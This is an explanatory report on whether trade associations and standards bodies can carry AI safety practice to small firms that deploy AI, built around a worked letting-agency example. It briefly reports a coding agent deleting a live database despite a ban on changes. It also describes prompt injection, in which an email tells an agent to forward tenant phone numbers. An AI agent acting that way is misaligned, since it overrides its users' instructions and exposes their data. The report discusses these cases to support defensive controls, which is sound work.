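# Industry associations as a route for AI safety practice to reach small firms

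## Which small firms use AI, and what does AI safety ask of them?

An industry association is a membership body of firms in one trade, or of small firms generally, that advises its members and lobbies for them. Associations have long run training courses, certified members and written codes of practice, and some now give advice on artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour that nobody intended. Its working practices come largely from the laboratories that build the most advanced models. The typical firm that uses AI is small, uses software that another company built, and has no AI specialist on its staff. The "association route" is the idea that trade associations, professional bodies and standards groups might pass the laboratories' safety practices on to such firms. Whether it works depends first on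 who the firms are and what they do with AI.

### Developers and deployers

The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), adapts a set of G7 principles for smaller firms. It distinguishes developers, who design, build and train AI systems, from deployers, who put them to use in a particular setting. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". The toolkit also uses the OECD's limit of fewer than 250 employees for an SME. A "small deployer" is therefore a firm within that limit that uses other companies' AI and develops no models.

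A dental practice that subscribes to a booking chatbot is a deployer. It remains one if it gives the chatbot its price list and opening hours, because this doesn't change the underlying model. The distinction between deployer and developer becomes less clear when a firm retrains a model on its own records, but few small firms do this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 4,450 British businesses, found that 2% of the sole traders that used AI had used data to train or improve such systems, compared with 13% of large firms.

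The ceiling of 250 covers very different businesses. A manufacturer with 200 staff may well have an IT manager and a lawyer on call, but a shop with four staff has neither. The shop is much more typical, since about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve.

### How many small firms use AI

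Official surveys show that AI use rises with firm size, but they differ on the level. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has figures for June 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the six months to May. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts only firms with at least ten staff. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026) gives Eurostat's 2025 results, and *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) gives those for Germany. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) published the Irish figures for 2025.

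| Place and period | Smaller firms | Medium-sized firms | 250 staff or more | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, June 2026 | 28% (0–9 staff) | – | 49% | ONS |
| UK, October 2025 to January 2026, firms with digital data only | 40% (sole traders), 41% (up to 9 staff), 51% (10–49) | 58% (50–249) | 82% | *UK Business Data Survey 2026* |
| US, to May 2026 | under 20% (up to 4 staff) | 32% (100–249) | 37% | U.S. Census Bureau |
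| EU, 2025 | 17% (10–49 staff) | – | 55% | AI World |
| Germany, 2025 | 23% (10–49 staff) | – | 57% | *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17% (small) | 29% (medium) | 58% | CSO |

In Europe, large firms' lead over small ones in AI use grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to AI World. Small firms still make up most of the firms that use AI, at least in the United States, because 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 staff.

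A firm's industry matters at least as much as its size in whether it uses AI. The ONS found that among British firms with ten or more staff, 58% of those in information and communication used AI, compared with 13% of those in construction. Among firms using AI, 17% of those with up to nine staff reported extensive use, compared with 9% of the largest, though the question is new and large firms were often unsure how to answer it.

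Surveys of AI use give very different figures, and Allen thinks the most likely main cause is that they sample different groups and count different things. Allen compared three American surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms used AI, another that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and the third that 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. The third figure weights each firm by its headcount. If nine firms with five staff each don't use AI and one firm with 455 staff does, then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does.

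This weighting explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, it raises the Bureau's own figure from 18% to 32%, still far short of 78%. The wording of the survey question must account for some of the rest. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about "any business function" instead, measured use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, more than doubling.

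Survey results also depend on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Allen suspects that senior managers now feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI. Employees, however, may use tools that the firm does not count. The ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education, at a time when 35% of firms with ten or more staff reported any use.

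Britain's latest government survey of AI adoption found that 32% of businesses use AI, up from 16% a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Business groups and software companies report higher figures. The British Chambers of Commerce found 54% in a survey whose respondents were nearly all small or medium-sized firms (IT Brief UK, 2026, *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports 66% for American small businesses. Intuit, which sells accounting software, found 88% in Britain (Business Quarter, 2026, *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption*).

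Differences in method may explain some of that excess. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also reported that 78% of AI users expect limits on access to slow their growth, a figure it can use in its lobbying on AI law. For the smallest firms, the official figures are the safer guide. They put AI use at just under a fifth in the United States and up to about two fifths in one British survey.

### What can go wrong

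Small firms mostly use AI for modest tasks, though these can still harm the firm or the people it deals with. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that 28% of firms with up to nine staff used AI to look things up, 7% to draft code and 4% to run a customer-service chatbot.

The most ordinary harm is a data leak. A bookkeeper who pastes a client's tax return into a free chatbot has sent it to another company, and whether that company may keep it depends on terms of service that the bookkeeper has probably not read. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, therefore lists control of data first among its protections for small organisations. It advises them to read the terms, filter what leaves the firm, and ask a lawyer about sensitive records. The owner may not even know that the tool is in use. CSET cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in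 which about 80% of the AI users at smaller firms had no explicit permission from their employer. Microsoft sells AI tools and the figure is now old, but the British gap between employees' use and firms' use also suggests that employees are using AI without approval.

A firm can also rely on false AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their small firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The remedy is to have someone who knows the subject check the work before it goes out, although this is tedious.

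Unfair decisions about people are harder for a small firm to catch. An employer might use software to rank job applicants, or a letting agent might use it to score tenants, and the software might mark down one group without good reason. So far, only about 5% of British firms that use AI report any fully automated decisions. CSET advises firms to test for bias where AI contributes to decisions. But a business that hires three people a year will never have enough cases of its own to reveal a pattern. It has to rely on the vendor's tests or have a person make the decision.

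Agents are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps, such as sending emails or changing records, without waiting for approval of each one. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a business for software entrepreneurs, at a time when he had forbidden changes. CSET recommends least privilege, an old rule from computer security that a system should have access only to the data and actions its task requires. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, even if it misinterprets an instruction.

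### Guidance written for laboratories

Frontier-level guidance consists of principles, codes and practices for developers of the most advanced models. In 2023 the G7 launched the eleven Hiroshima Process guiding principles, which range from testing before release to protecting personal data. A companion code of conduct lists recommended actions under the principles, and the OECD has since added a framework for companies to report publicly on how they apply the code. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to say how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Model makers can use the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Several laboratories also have their own frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework,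 which tie stricter safeguards to more capable models.

Little of this is addressed to a firm with no AI staff, and for a fair reason. The first Hiroshima principle calls for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and for developers to keep records of their datasets and design decisions. Only the developer can do this work, since a deployer such as a bakery never sees the datasets, but every deployer benefits when it is done well. The deployer controls things the developer cannot see, such as which records staff paste in, who reads the answer before a customer does, and what an agent has permission to access or change. The second Hiroshima principle comes closest to covering these, since it includes using systems as intended and watching for incidents after release, but it doesn't explain how a small firm could do either.

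CSET argues that most general AI guidance for organisations claims to apply to everyone but assumes abundant resources. A large company can appoint a chief AI officer and convene a review board, while in a firm of six, one person takes on AI alongside duties such as payroll and fire safety. Participants at the workshop behind the Canadian toolkit reported too little in-house expertise to put the G7 principles into practice. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 19% of AI-using firms that had heard of regulatory guidance on AI found it clear and easy to understand. CSET sees a risk that small firms will either give up the benefits of AI or use it without adequate protection.

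Small size helps in one respect, because an owner who works near the person using the chatbot can notice a bad answer and change the practice the same day, without a committee. But such an owner lacks a short, trustworthy account of the few precautions that matter in that trade, which an industry body might provide.

### Associations, professional bodies and standards bodies

The bodies that might provide it differ in whom they answer to and what they can enforce. An industry association has firms as members and gets most of its income from subscriptions, events and sponsorship. It can write a code, make compliance a condition of membership and expel firms that ignore it, but in most trades an expelled firm can carry on trading. Some associations also certify firms. BBB National Programs' *Trade Associations and the Growing Role of Industry Self-Regulation* gives the example of the Receivables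 Management Association International, which certifies debt collectors against requirements stricter than the law. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and advocates for them, so its admission that critics find some associations' efforts "insufficient or self-serving" carries some weight. Its main example of an association active in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop advanced models. Small firms that deploy AI need a different kind of association, either a federation of small businesses or one that represents a single trade.

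Professional bodies enrol individuals, such as lawyers or accountants, who pay fees to belong and often to qualify. Their powers vary widely. The State Bar of California investigates lawyers and can ask the state's supreme court to disbar them, while the American Bar Association, which lawyers join by choice, can only advise. Where a body can discipline its members, that power covers practices of every size, because even a lawyer who works alone needs a licence.

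Standards bodies write technical or management standards through committees of experts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards bodies and earns its income from their fees and from selling its standards. ISO/IEC 42001, its 2023 standard on managing AI, is meant for organisations of any size. No standards body can compel a firm to follow a standard, but firms come under pressure to do so when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law.

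### Three verdicts and how to test them

Advocates and critics of the association route tend not to address each other's arguments, partly because they make different claims. One claim is that the route is effective, meaning that firms that receive an association's guidance improve their practice more than they would have without it. This is hard to establish. If members of a trade body handle customer data better than non-members do, the guidance may have worked, or careful firms may be more likely to join. A fair test follows both groups from before the guidance appears, or finds some firms that received it by chance.

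Guidance is captured if its content favours those who pay for it or write it over the firms and customers it is meant to serve. Sponsorship by an AI vendor is a reason to check for capture, but it isn't evidence of it. The evidence would be in the text, such as advice to buy where a neutral adviser would recommend waiting, or silence about a risk that is expensive for the sponsor to fix. Comparing the guide with one from a body that has no such sponsor would make these problems easier to see.

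A third possibility is that adoption is symbolic, with firms changing their paperwork but not how they work. Testing this requires measuring both, and the paperwork is much easier to measure. In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 3% of AI-using sole traders had a formal written AI policy, as did 8% of firms with up to nine staff, 17% of those with 10 to 49 and 56% of large firms. An association could raise the lower figures within months by sending every member a template, but someone would still have to check whether daily practice had changed, for example whether a bookkeeper had stopped pasting tax returns into a chatbot.

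The same guide can be partly effective, partly captured and partly symbolic. For example, a guide paid for by a software vendor might persuade members to keep client records out of free chatbots, which makes it effective on data. It might also steer them towards the vendor's own product when a cheaper one would do, which makes it captured on purchasing. If it supplies a bias-testing policy that members merely sign and file, it is symbolic on bias. For a single practice in a single firm, the guide cannot be both effective and symbolic, since the practice either changed or it did not. It can be captured in either case, because a vendor's interest and a small firm's interest sometimes coincide.

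## How does guidance written for AI laboratories become advice for a small firm?

Someone has to rewrite laboratory guidance before an association can hand it to its members. The rewriter can keep each duty, simplify it, pass it to the vendor or drop it. Two versions for small firms are detailed enough for a reader to trace each duty. The G7 toolkit from ISED starts from the Hiroshima Process principles, and CSET's version starts from 52 guidance documents.

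### From the Hiroshima principles to the G7 toolkit

ISED based the toolkit on an online workshop in July 2025 and a follow-up survey, which together drew more than 260 participants from governments, non-profits, universities and firms of all sizes in 26 countries. Participants most often named three of the eleven principles as hard for small firms to apply: Principle 1 on managing risk, Principle 2 on problems after release, and Principle 10 on technical standards. ISED adapted only those three for small firms and included the other eight in an annex in their original wording.

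Principle 1 calls for red-teaming, by independent outsiders as well as the developer's own staff, and for traceable records. In ISED's version, a firm considers what could go wrong before it gives a task to AI, and whether AI suits the task at all. Where the risk is elevated, it can buy from "a trusted third party" that has tested the product or supplied a proper manual. The firm still considers the risks, in a simpler form, but testing moves to the vendor and ISED's version omits traceable records.

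Principle 2, on proper use and monitoring after release, also encourages organisations to let outsiders report problems and to keep records of the reports. ISED keeps the monitoring, but only for uses with elevated risk. In its example, a firm may need to work with the developer on a fix if its customer-service chatbot "systematically gives inaccurate information" or if users can divert it to other purposes. ISED leaves out the reporting channel and the records. Both would be worth including, because an email address and a spreadsheet would provide them, and a firm without records will struggle to tell a systematic error from an isolated one.

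Under Principle 10, developers should help write technical standards and use them. ISED advises small firms to adopt recognised standards, prefer vendors whose products conform to them, and look for chances to join the discussions that set them. The last is close to the original duty but is the least realistic of the three, because the owner of a small shop won't spend days on a standards committee. An association, however, could send one person on behalf of hundreds of owners.

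The principles that participants found hardest may not be the ones small firms most need. Data leaks are the most common harm that small deployers face, but ISED offers no small-firm version of Principle 11, which covers personal data, because it was not among the three they found hardest.

ISED refers readers to more than a dozen other resources. They include a Canadian standard for organisations with fewer than 500 staff, a Council of Europe method for assessing effects on human rights and democracy, and ISO/IEC 42001. Several of these resources are frameworks, although workshop participants had complained that they lacked the expertise to apply one.

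### From 7,000 practices to five steps

CSET's researchers first reduced the volume of guidance. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into 258 recommendations, each replacing about 30 on average. Merging need not lose much, because one sentence can cover thirty reports that all recommend limiting who can use a system. The result is still very broad. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* lists 34 topics, including physical security and workforce training, and many of the practices are ordinary good management of technology.

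*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) then splits each recommendation into pairs of an action and its subject. For example, a recommendation that an organisation articulate its mission, develop a strategy, and align its IT initiatives and systems with its goals yields four pairs, the first of which is "articulate mission". The paper groups the 814 pairs from the 258 recommendations into 232 steps and assigns them to nineteen teams, such as finance, supply chain, and trust and safety, each with its own chief officer. A firm with a dozen staff would have fewer people than the guide has teams. Crichton, Reddy and Ji accept that the guide still treats very different organisations alike, and CSET plans to tailor the guidance in later work.

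For small firms, CSET has meanwhile reduced the advice to five first steps:

1. Assess whether the firm is ready for AI. CSET considers "not yet" a respectable answer, because early research suggests that small businesses gain from letting others go first.
2. Write rules for employees' own use of AI tools, and train them. CSET expects this to work better than a crackdown.
3. Choose a suitable task, preferably a repetitive one in which AI supports a person.
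4. Limit the project. The firm rents a cloud service instead of building one, restricts what the system can reach and do, and runs a pilot before a wider launch.
5. Put a few protections first: control of data, basic cybersecurity and testing.

An existing manager takes charge of all this, and CSET wants the firm to be clear about who that is.

Cutting the 232 steps to five, unlike the earlier merging, required CSET to decide what a small firm could leave undone. CSET explains why each step is worthwhile but doesn't estimate how much harm each one prevents. The choices look sensible, but an association that adapts them for dentists or florists will have to reconsider some of them.

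### Which duties survive

The table follows the main duties from the laboratory guidance into the two sets of advice for small firms.

| Original duty | Small-firm version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what a system can access and do | Give it only the access and actions its task requires (CSET) | Kept |
| Keep a person in control of autonomous systems | Make sure someone can oversee the system in practice (CSET) | Kept |
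| Monitor for incidents and misuse | Check the chatbot's answers and contact the developer about faults (ISED) | Simplified |
| Protect personal data | Read the vendor's terms and filter what staff send (CSET); no version from ISED | Simplified or dropped |
| Test the system before release | Buy from a vendor that has tested it (ISED); check the vendor's claims as well (CSET) | Passed to the vendor, wholly or partly |
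| Help write technical standards | Prefer vendors that conform to standards, and join discussions (ISED) | Simplified, and partly passed to the vendor |
| Record reported incidents | None | Dropped |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | None | Dropped |
| Protect model weights | None | Dropped |

The last two duties are central to AI safety in the laboratories, and Crichton and colleagues include both in their full guide. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by attacking a computer network. The result depends mainly on the model, so one competent test by the developer serves every customer. Letting agents would add nothing by repeating the test, because they have no specialists to run it and cannot retrain or withhold the model.

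Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But a firm that uses a cloud service never holds a copy, so it has no weights to protect. A firm that downloads an open-weight model does hold a copy, but those weights are already public. It has reason to protect them if it retrains the model on its own records, since an attacker might recover some of those records from the retrained weights.

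Human review, monitoring and limits on access still apply to a small firm because they concern how an individual firm sets up the model. They can also be scaled down. A large company may need a central identity system and a team to control access, but the manager of a small firm can open a settings page and switch off whatever the tool doesn't need, if the vendor's defaults haven't already done so.

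The two translations disagree about testing. ISED would leave it to the vendor, while CSET advises the firm to examine the vendor's documentation and then run its own tests under realistic and stressed conditions. CSET has the better case, because a vendor can test the model but has never seen the firm's price list or its customers' questions. Crichton and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating safety in the setting where a system will operate, as well as for the model in isolation.

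### A letting agency with a chatbot and an agent

A British letting agency with 12 staff might use two AI systems. A chatbot on its website answers questions from applicants and tenants, and an AI agent reads the shared mailbox, sends email and changes viewing appointments. A property-software company supplies both and runs them on a model from a large AI developer.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, explains in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a firm is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even when another company designed or provides the agent. The firm must also check that the supplier has taken proper steps to train it. A small firm can therefore leave much of the testing to its vendor, but it remains liable, and a breach can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

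The office manager takes charge and starts with the chatbot. The manager gives it the property listings, office hours and free viewing slots, but no tenant files, so it cannot reveal what is in them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business*, written with New Zealand's cyber agency and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia, advises that a qualified person should review a chatbot's legal advice before anyone acts on it. The manager therefore sends questions about deposits or eviction to a member of staff. A notice tells visitors that they are talking to a machine, which the CMA expects wherever that fact might affect their decisions.

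The agent needs tighter limits because it can act. Crichton and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's actions and requiring human approval for the consequential ones. The manager allows the agent to move one appointment at a time and to send confirmations from a template. It saves any other email as a draft until someone approves it, and it also needs approval to change several bookings at once. The agent has no access to the tenant database or the account that holds deposits.

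These limits also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker disguises instructions as an ordinary request. An email about a viewing might contain an instruction to forward every tenant's phone number, but this agent has no access to the numbers.

Before the launch, the manager asks the chatbot 30 real questions from last month's inbox and tries to make it quote a wrong rent. One colleague then works with the agent for two weeks before the others start. CSET recommends this kind of pilot and staged launch, here scaled to what the agency can manage.

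Monitoring a sample of conversations afterwards takes little time but can miss serious errors for weeks. Suppose the chatbot has 200 conversations a week and the manager spends 40 minutes reading a random 20 of them, at two minutes each. If two of the 200 contain a serious error, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 19%. The manager would need about five weeks, on average, to find the problem, although a complaint might reveal it sooner. The agency can probably tolerate that delay if the error is a wrong closing time, but not if the AI agent has been cancelling viewings or promising flats to the wrong people, so actions like these need approval beforehand.

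### Can the agency choose a trusted vendor?

ISED's guidance relies on trusted vendors for the riskier uses of AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise advises small firms to choose chatbot platforms that are "reputable, trustworthy and committed to security". The agency's manager cannot follow this advice as it stands, because it doesn't explain how to tell a trustworthy vendor from one that is merely persuasive.

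Part of the guidance breaks down into questions the manager can answer. The Australian checklist covers what data the tool collects, where the data goes, who owns it, whether the vendor will train models on it, and what happens after a security incident. The manager should be able to find most of the answers in an afternoon by reading the contract and privacy policy. If an answer is unsatisfactory, a firm of 12 will rarely be able to negotiate, but it can look for another supplier.

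The Australian guide suggests that signs of a vendor's commitment to security include ISO 27001, an information-security standard, and the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Auditors certify companies against ISO 27001, so the agency can ask to see the certificate. But the certificate covers how the vendor manages information security, so a certified vendor's chatbot can still misstate a tenant's rights. NIST issues no certificates for its framework, so the agency has to rely on the vendor's word that it follows the framework.

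ISED also points small firms to the Canadian government's public list of AI suppliers, which it describes as pre-vetted. Such a list would spare a letting agency's manager much of the work of judging suppliers, but Canada compiled it for government purchasing, and a company that sells booking software to letting agents has little reason to be on it. The letting agency also depends on the developer of the underlying model, and probably has no contract with that developer.

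How well the product works is the hardest thing to establish. The manager's 30 questions will reveal a bad chatbot, but they are too few to show whether one that gives plausible answers treats applicants from different backgrounds alike. CSET suggests bringing in outside experts, though for one small agency their fee could exceed the price of the software.

An association could spread that cost. If most letting agents buy from the same few suppliers, their association could test each product once, with thousands of questions, and publish the results. A ministers' statement on AI adoption by small firms (G7, 2025) encouraged such pooling, including collaborative procurement and the joint hiring of experts. It also named chambers of commerce and sectoral associations among the "trusted intermediaries" that could promote the use of AI. An association that promotes AI may find it awkward to report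 that a popular product has failed its tests.

### How quickly the advice goes out of date

Advice has to keep up with the products that firms can buy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the time horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, or grew less than fourfold a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

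The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is better established than the length of those horizons. Cotra, who works at METR, describes two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with estimated horizons of about five and twelve hours. The margin of error on the second estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's figures with more of the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons proved less certain.

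Guides take months to write. ISED held its workshop in July 2025 and lists the toolkit among the resources accompanying the outcomes of the G7 ministers' meeting that December. The gap between the two events was more than four months, which is longer than one doubling takes at the current pace. Crichton and colleagues stopped collecting sources in late 2025, published their guide in April 2026 and call it a snapshot.

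Coverage of agents is the clearest test of whether a guide is up to date. The Australian guide doesn't cover them, although its New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026), came out only in January. Two months later, the Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit that advises small firms on cybersecurity, published *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026), a guide devoted to agents.

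| Guidance | Date | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | Late 2025 | None |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | January 2026 | None |
| CMA | March 2026 | Main subject |
| Cyber Readiness Institute | March 2026 | Main subject |
| Crichton and colleagues | April 2026 | Several steps, including limits on actions |
| CSET's five steps | 2026 | Brief advice on limits and human oversight |

The two oldest of the six guides are the two that omit agents, though six guides are too few to prove a trend. The letting agency could take its chatbot rules from either, but neither covers an assistant that sends email. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI for Small & Medium-Sized Businesses* warns in its summary that agents may expose sensitive information, act on incomplete instructions or be manipulated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial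 Intelligence* advises federal departments that agents need governance beyond what its earlier guide to generative AI covers. The toolkit for small firms from Canada's G7 presidency has no equivalent advice.

METR's tasks are mostly software work, so a tenfold rise in the time horizon doesn't make a letting agent's chatbot ten times more useful or more dangerous. The rise matters most for advice that depends on what AI cannot yet do, because that advice goes out of date fastest. CSET advises small firms to treat AI-written code as a rapid prototype and to avoid automating whole business processes. Models now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so the advice about code already looks too cautious about what they can do. A firm where nobody can read code still has good reason to follow it.

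Advice on permissions lasts longer. The agency's agent should not have access to the deposit account however capable it is, and a more capable agent could do more damage there. Human review also remains good advice, but it takes more work as agents take on longer jobs. A manager can approve ten draft emails a day, but not several hundred separate actions. An association that revises its guide once a year could probably leave the page on permissions alone, but it would have to rewrite the page on what agents can do and reassess how much checking its members can manage.

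## What have industry bodies told their members about AI?

Industry bodies' guidance on AI ranges from web articles that a small firm can ignore to standards that an auditor checks. This difference matters because busy owners tend to put off anything that no customer, inspector or licensing body asks about. Much of what associations have issued so far is advice, and nobody checks whether members follow it.

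### One advertising guide in two versions

The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) is voluntary guidance for British advertisers, agencies, media owners and their technology suppliers. The association published a separate version for small firms on the same day in February. Comparing the two shows what the association thought its smaller members did not need.

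A working group led by the Advertising Association wrote the guide. The association lists advertisers, agencies, media and technology companies, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulator, among the participants, but no small-business body. A notice from the Alliance of Independent Agencies, with the same title as the guide, also lists government officials. The file name of the small-firm version includes "Final with DCMS comments", so the Department for Culture, Media and Sport evidently reviewed it.

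The full guide has eight principles, most of them followed by a list of actions. It sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk by the harm they could do to consumers. An AI-generated advertisement for a loan is high risk and needs a senior executive's approval and several reviews. A general advertisement that shows nobody's likeness needs only automated screening and an occasional audit. An annex grades the practices under each principle as minimum, better or best.

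The small-firm version is half as long as the original. The Advertising Association says it removed the guidance on governance and the graded annex, reduced the principles from eight to six, and shortened each one. Shortening the principles did the most harm because it removed nearly all the instructions.

| Subject | Full guide | Small-firm version |
|---|---|---|
| Content that might confuse consumers | "would benefit from clear disclosure" | "requires clear disclosure" |
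| AI suppliers | Check their data handling, terms and rights to training data | No advice |
| Bias | Test across demographic groups, correct problems and keep records | Explains the risk but gives no steps |
| Human review | Three levels, matched to risk | In proportion to possible harm, with no levels |
| Monitoring | A separate principle, with checks from real-time to quarterly | One sentence under human oversight |
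| Harmful or exploitative content | A separate principle | No principle, though deceptive content remains off limits |
| Energy use | A separate principle | A separate principle |
| Staff training | Includes advice for smaller organisations | No advice |

The version of the guide meant for small firms leaves out the advice on suppliers, which a small agency that buys all its AI from others most needs and could follow by reading a contract. It also leaves out the training advice, a stranger omission because the full guide includes suggestions specifically for smaller organisations. The association suggests that they ask staff who use AI to read the guide, keep the main requirements in a shared document, and name one person to follow changes in regulation and brief the others.

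The choice of principles is also hard to defend. The full guide ranks consumer protection above environmental concerns, yet the small-firm version keeps the principle on energy and drops the one on harmful content. The dropped principle includes a rule that AI systems should not go into use if they "cannot reliably avoid harmful outputs". This rule is the closest the guide comes to the laboratories' promises to hold back a dangerous model.

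However, small firms get the firmer rule on disclosure. They may find it easier to apply, since a duty to disclose takes less judgement than a suggestion that disclosure would help. On most other subjects, a small agency would do better with the "minimum" column of the full guide's annex than with the shorter version. That column includes basic bias checks before a system goes into use and human review of high-risk work, and adding it would have lengthened the shorter version by only a page or two.

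Neither version creates new rules, so a firm faces no penalty for ignoring them. The ASA can still have a misleading advertisement withdrawn, because its codes apply however the advertiser made it. Neither version covers agents. The association plans to review the guide every 18 to 24 months, with extra updates when needed. At the pace METR reports, the time horizon of AI models would double at least five times between reviews.

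### American advice on hiring and data

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a 2026 guide to AI in hiring on CO—, its website for small businesses. The guide has four steps: describe the ideal candidate, write the job description, screen applicants and seek support. For screening, the Chamber suggests that AI can compare applications with the firm's criteria and "create a list of top candidates" for interview. It advises owners to revise job descriptions written by AI, and a general notice at the end recommends consulting a professional before any business decision.

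The guide says nothing about bias, although an unfair tool would do the most damage in screening. It also omits the law, as the business news site Business2Community points out. A small employer in New York City could follow all four of the Chamber's steps and still break the law, because since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

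The Chamber's article takes its survey figures from LinkedIn and recommends LinkedIn Hiring Pro, which LinkedIn sells, without mentioning the product's main risk. The recommendation and the omission are both signs of capture, though a writer in a hurry could produce the same article without any pressure from a vendor. The audience doesn't explain the omission, because *Using AI for Your Small Business*, from the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), is written for similar firms and warns near the start that AI brings legal and compliance risks.

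The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Business B(AI)sics Toolkit* does cover safety, through a free 30-minute online course that it promotes and Google supports. The course's five main topics include data security and responsible use, which would get six minutes each if the time were divided equally.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Secure Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Small and Medium-sized Businesses* (2026) deals mainly with data leaks. The institute built the guide on its existing cybersecurity programme, which covers passwords, software updates, phishing and secure storage. The owner answers ten questions about the firm, puts ten more to vendors and other partners, and finishes with five on cybersecurity. The questions include which AI tools employees use, approved or not, and whether a vendor puts the firm's data into public models.

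A sample policy follows, which the owner can adapt and issue to staff. It bars staff from entering confidential information into public tools and includes the rule "All output must be reviewed by a human before use." A page of questions and answers then explains the policy in plain language. This would be the easiest of all the advice described here for an owner with no technical knowledge to use.

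The institute's account of chatbots, however, is partly wrong. It divides them into public ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and private ones that serve a single organisation, and says that anything typed into a public one "is accessible to all". In fact the text goes to the company that runs the service, and other users cannot simply look it up.

The resulting rule is still good for free accounts. But the two categories leave out paid business subscriptions, under which vendors commonly agree not to train on a customer's data. Few small firms could run a private model, so for many of them these subscriptions are the realistic alternative to a free account. An owner who reads the guide won't know which rules apply to a business subscription.

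The institute also covers the reporting of mistakes, which ISED left out of its toolkit for small firms. One of its questions is whether employees would know how to report an AI-related mistake and would "feel safe" doing so. The sample policy makes employees less likely to feel safe, because they must sign a form that accepts dismissal as a possible penalty for breaking the rules. For example, a bookkeeper who pasted a client's tax return into a free chatbot would have some reason not to report it.

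### What the standards require

A standard sets definite requirements that a firm can follow and an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001 is intended for organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks an organisation uses to control its AI. The standard's structure follows older ISO standards on quality and information security.

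An organisation that adopts the standard has to do the following:

1. Decide which AI systems the management system covers, and whose needs and expectations it must take into account.
2. Adopt a written AI policy and assign responsibilities, with the commitment of top management.
3. Assess the risks, along with each system's possible effects on individuals, groups and society.
4. Choose measures to deal with the risks and compare them with the 38 controls in the standard's annex. A "statement of applicability" records which controls the organisation uses and why it leaves out the others.
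5. Make sure that the people involved are competent, and keep records as evidence.
6. Monitor the results, carry out internal audits and have management review the whole system at planned intervals.
7. Correct failures and deal with their causes.

The letting agency with 12 staff could do some of this quickly. Its scope would be one chatbot and one agent, and it could leave out most of the controls on development because it develops nothing. The internal audit would be harder because the standard requires impartial auditors, so the office manager who set up the chatbot could not audit that work. Another member of staff would have to learn to do the audit, or the agency would have to pay an outsider.

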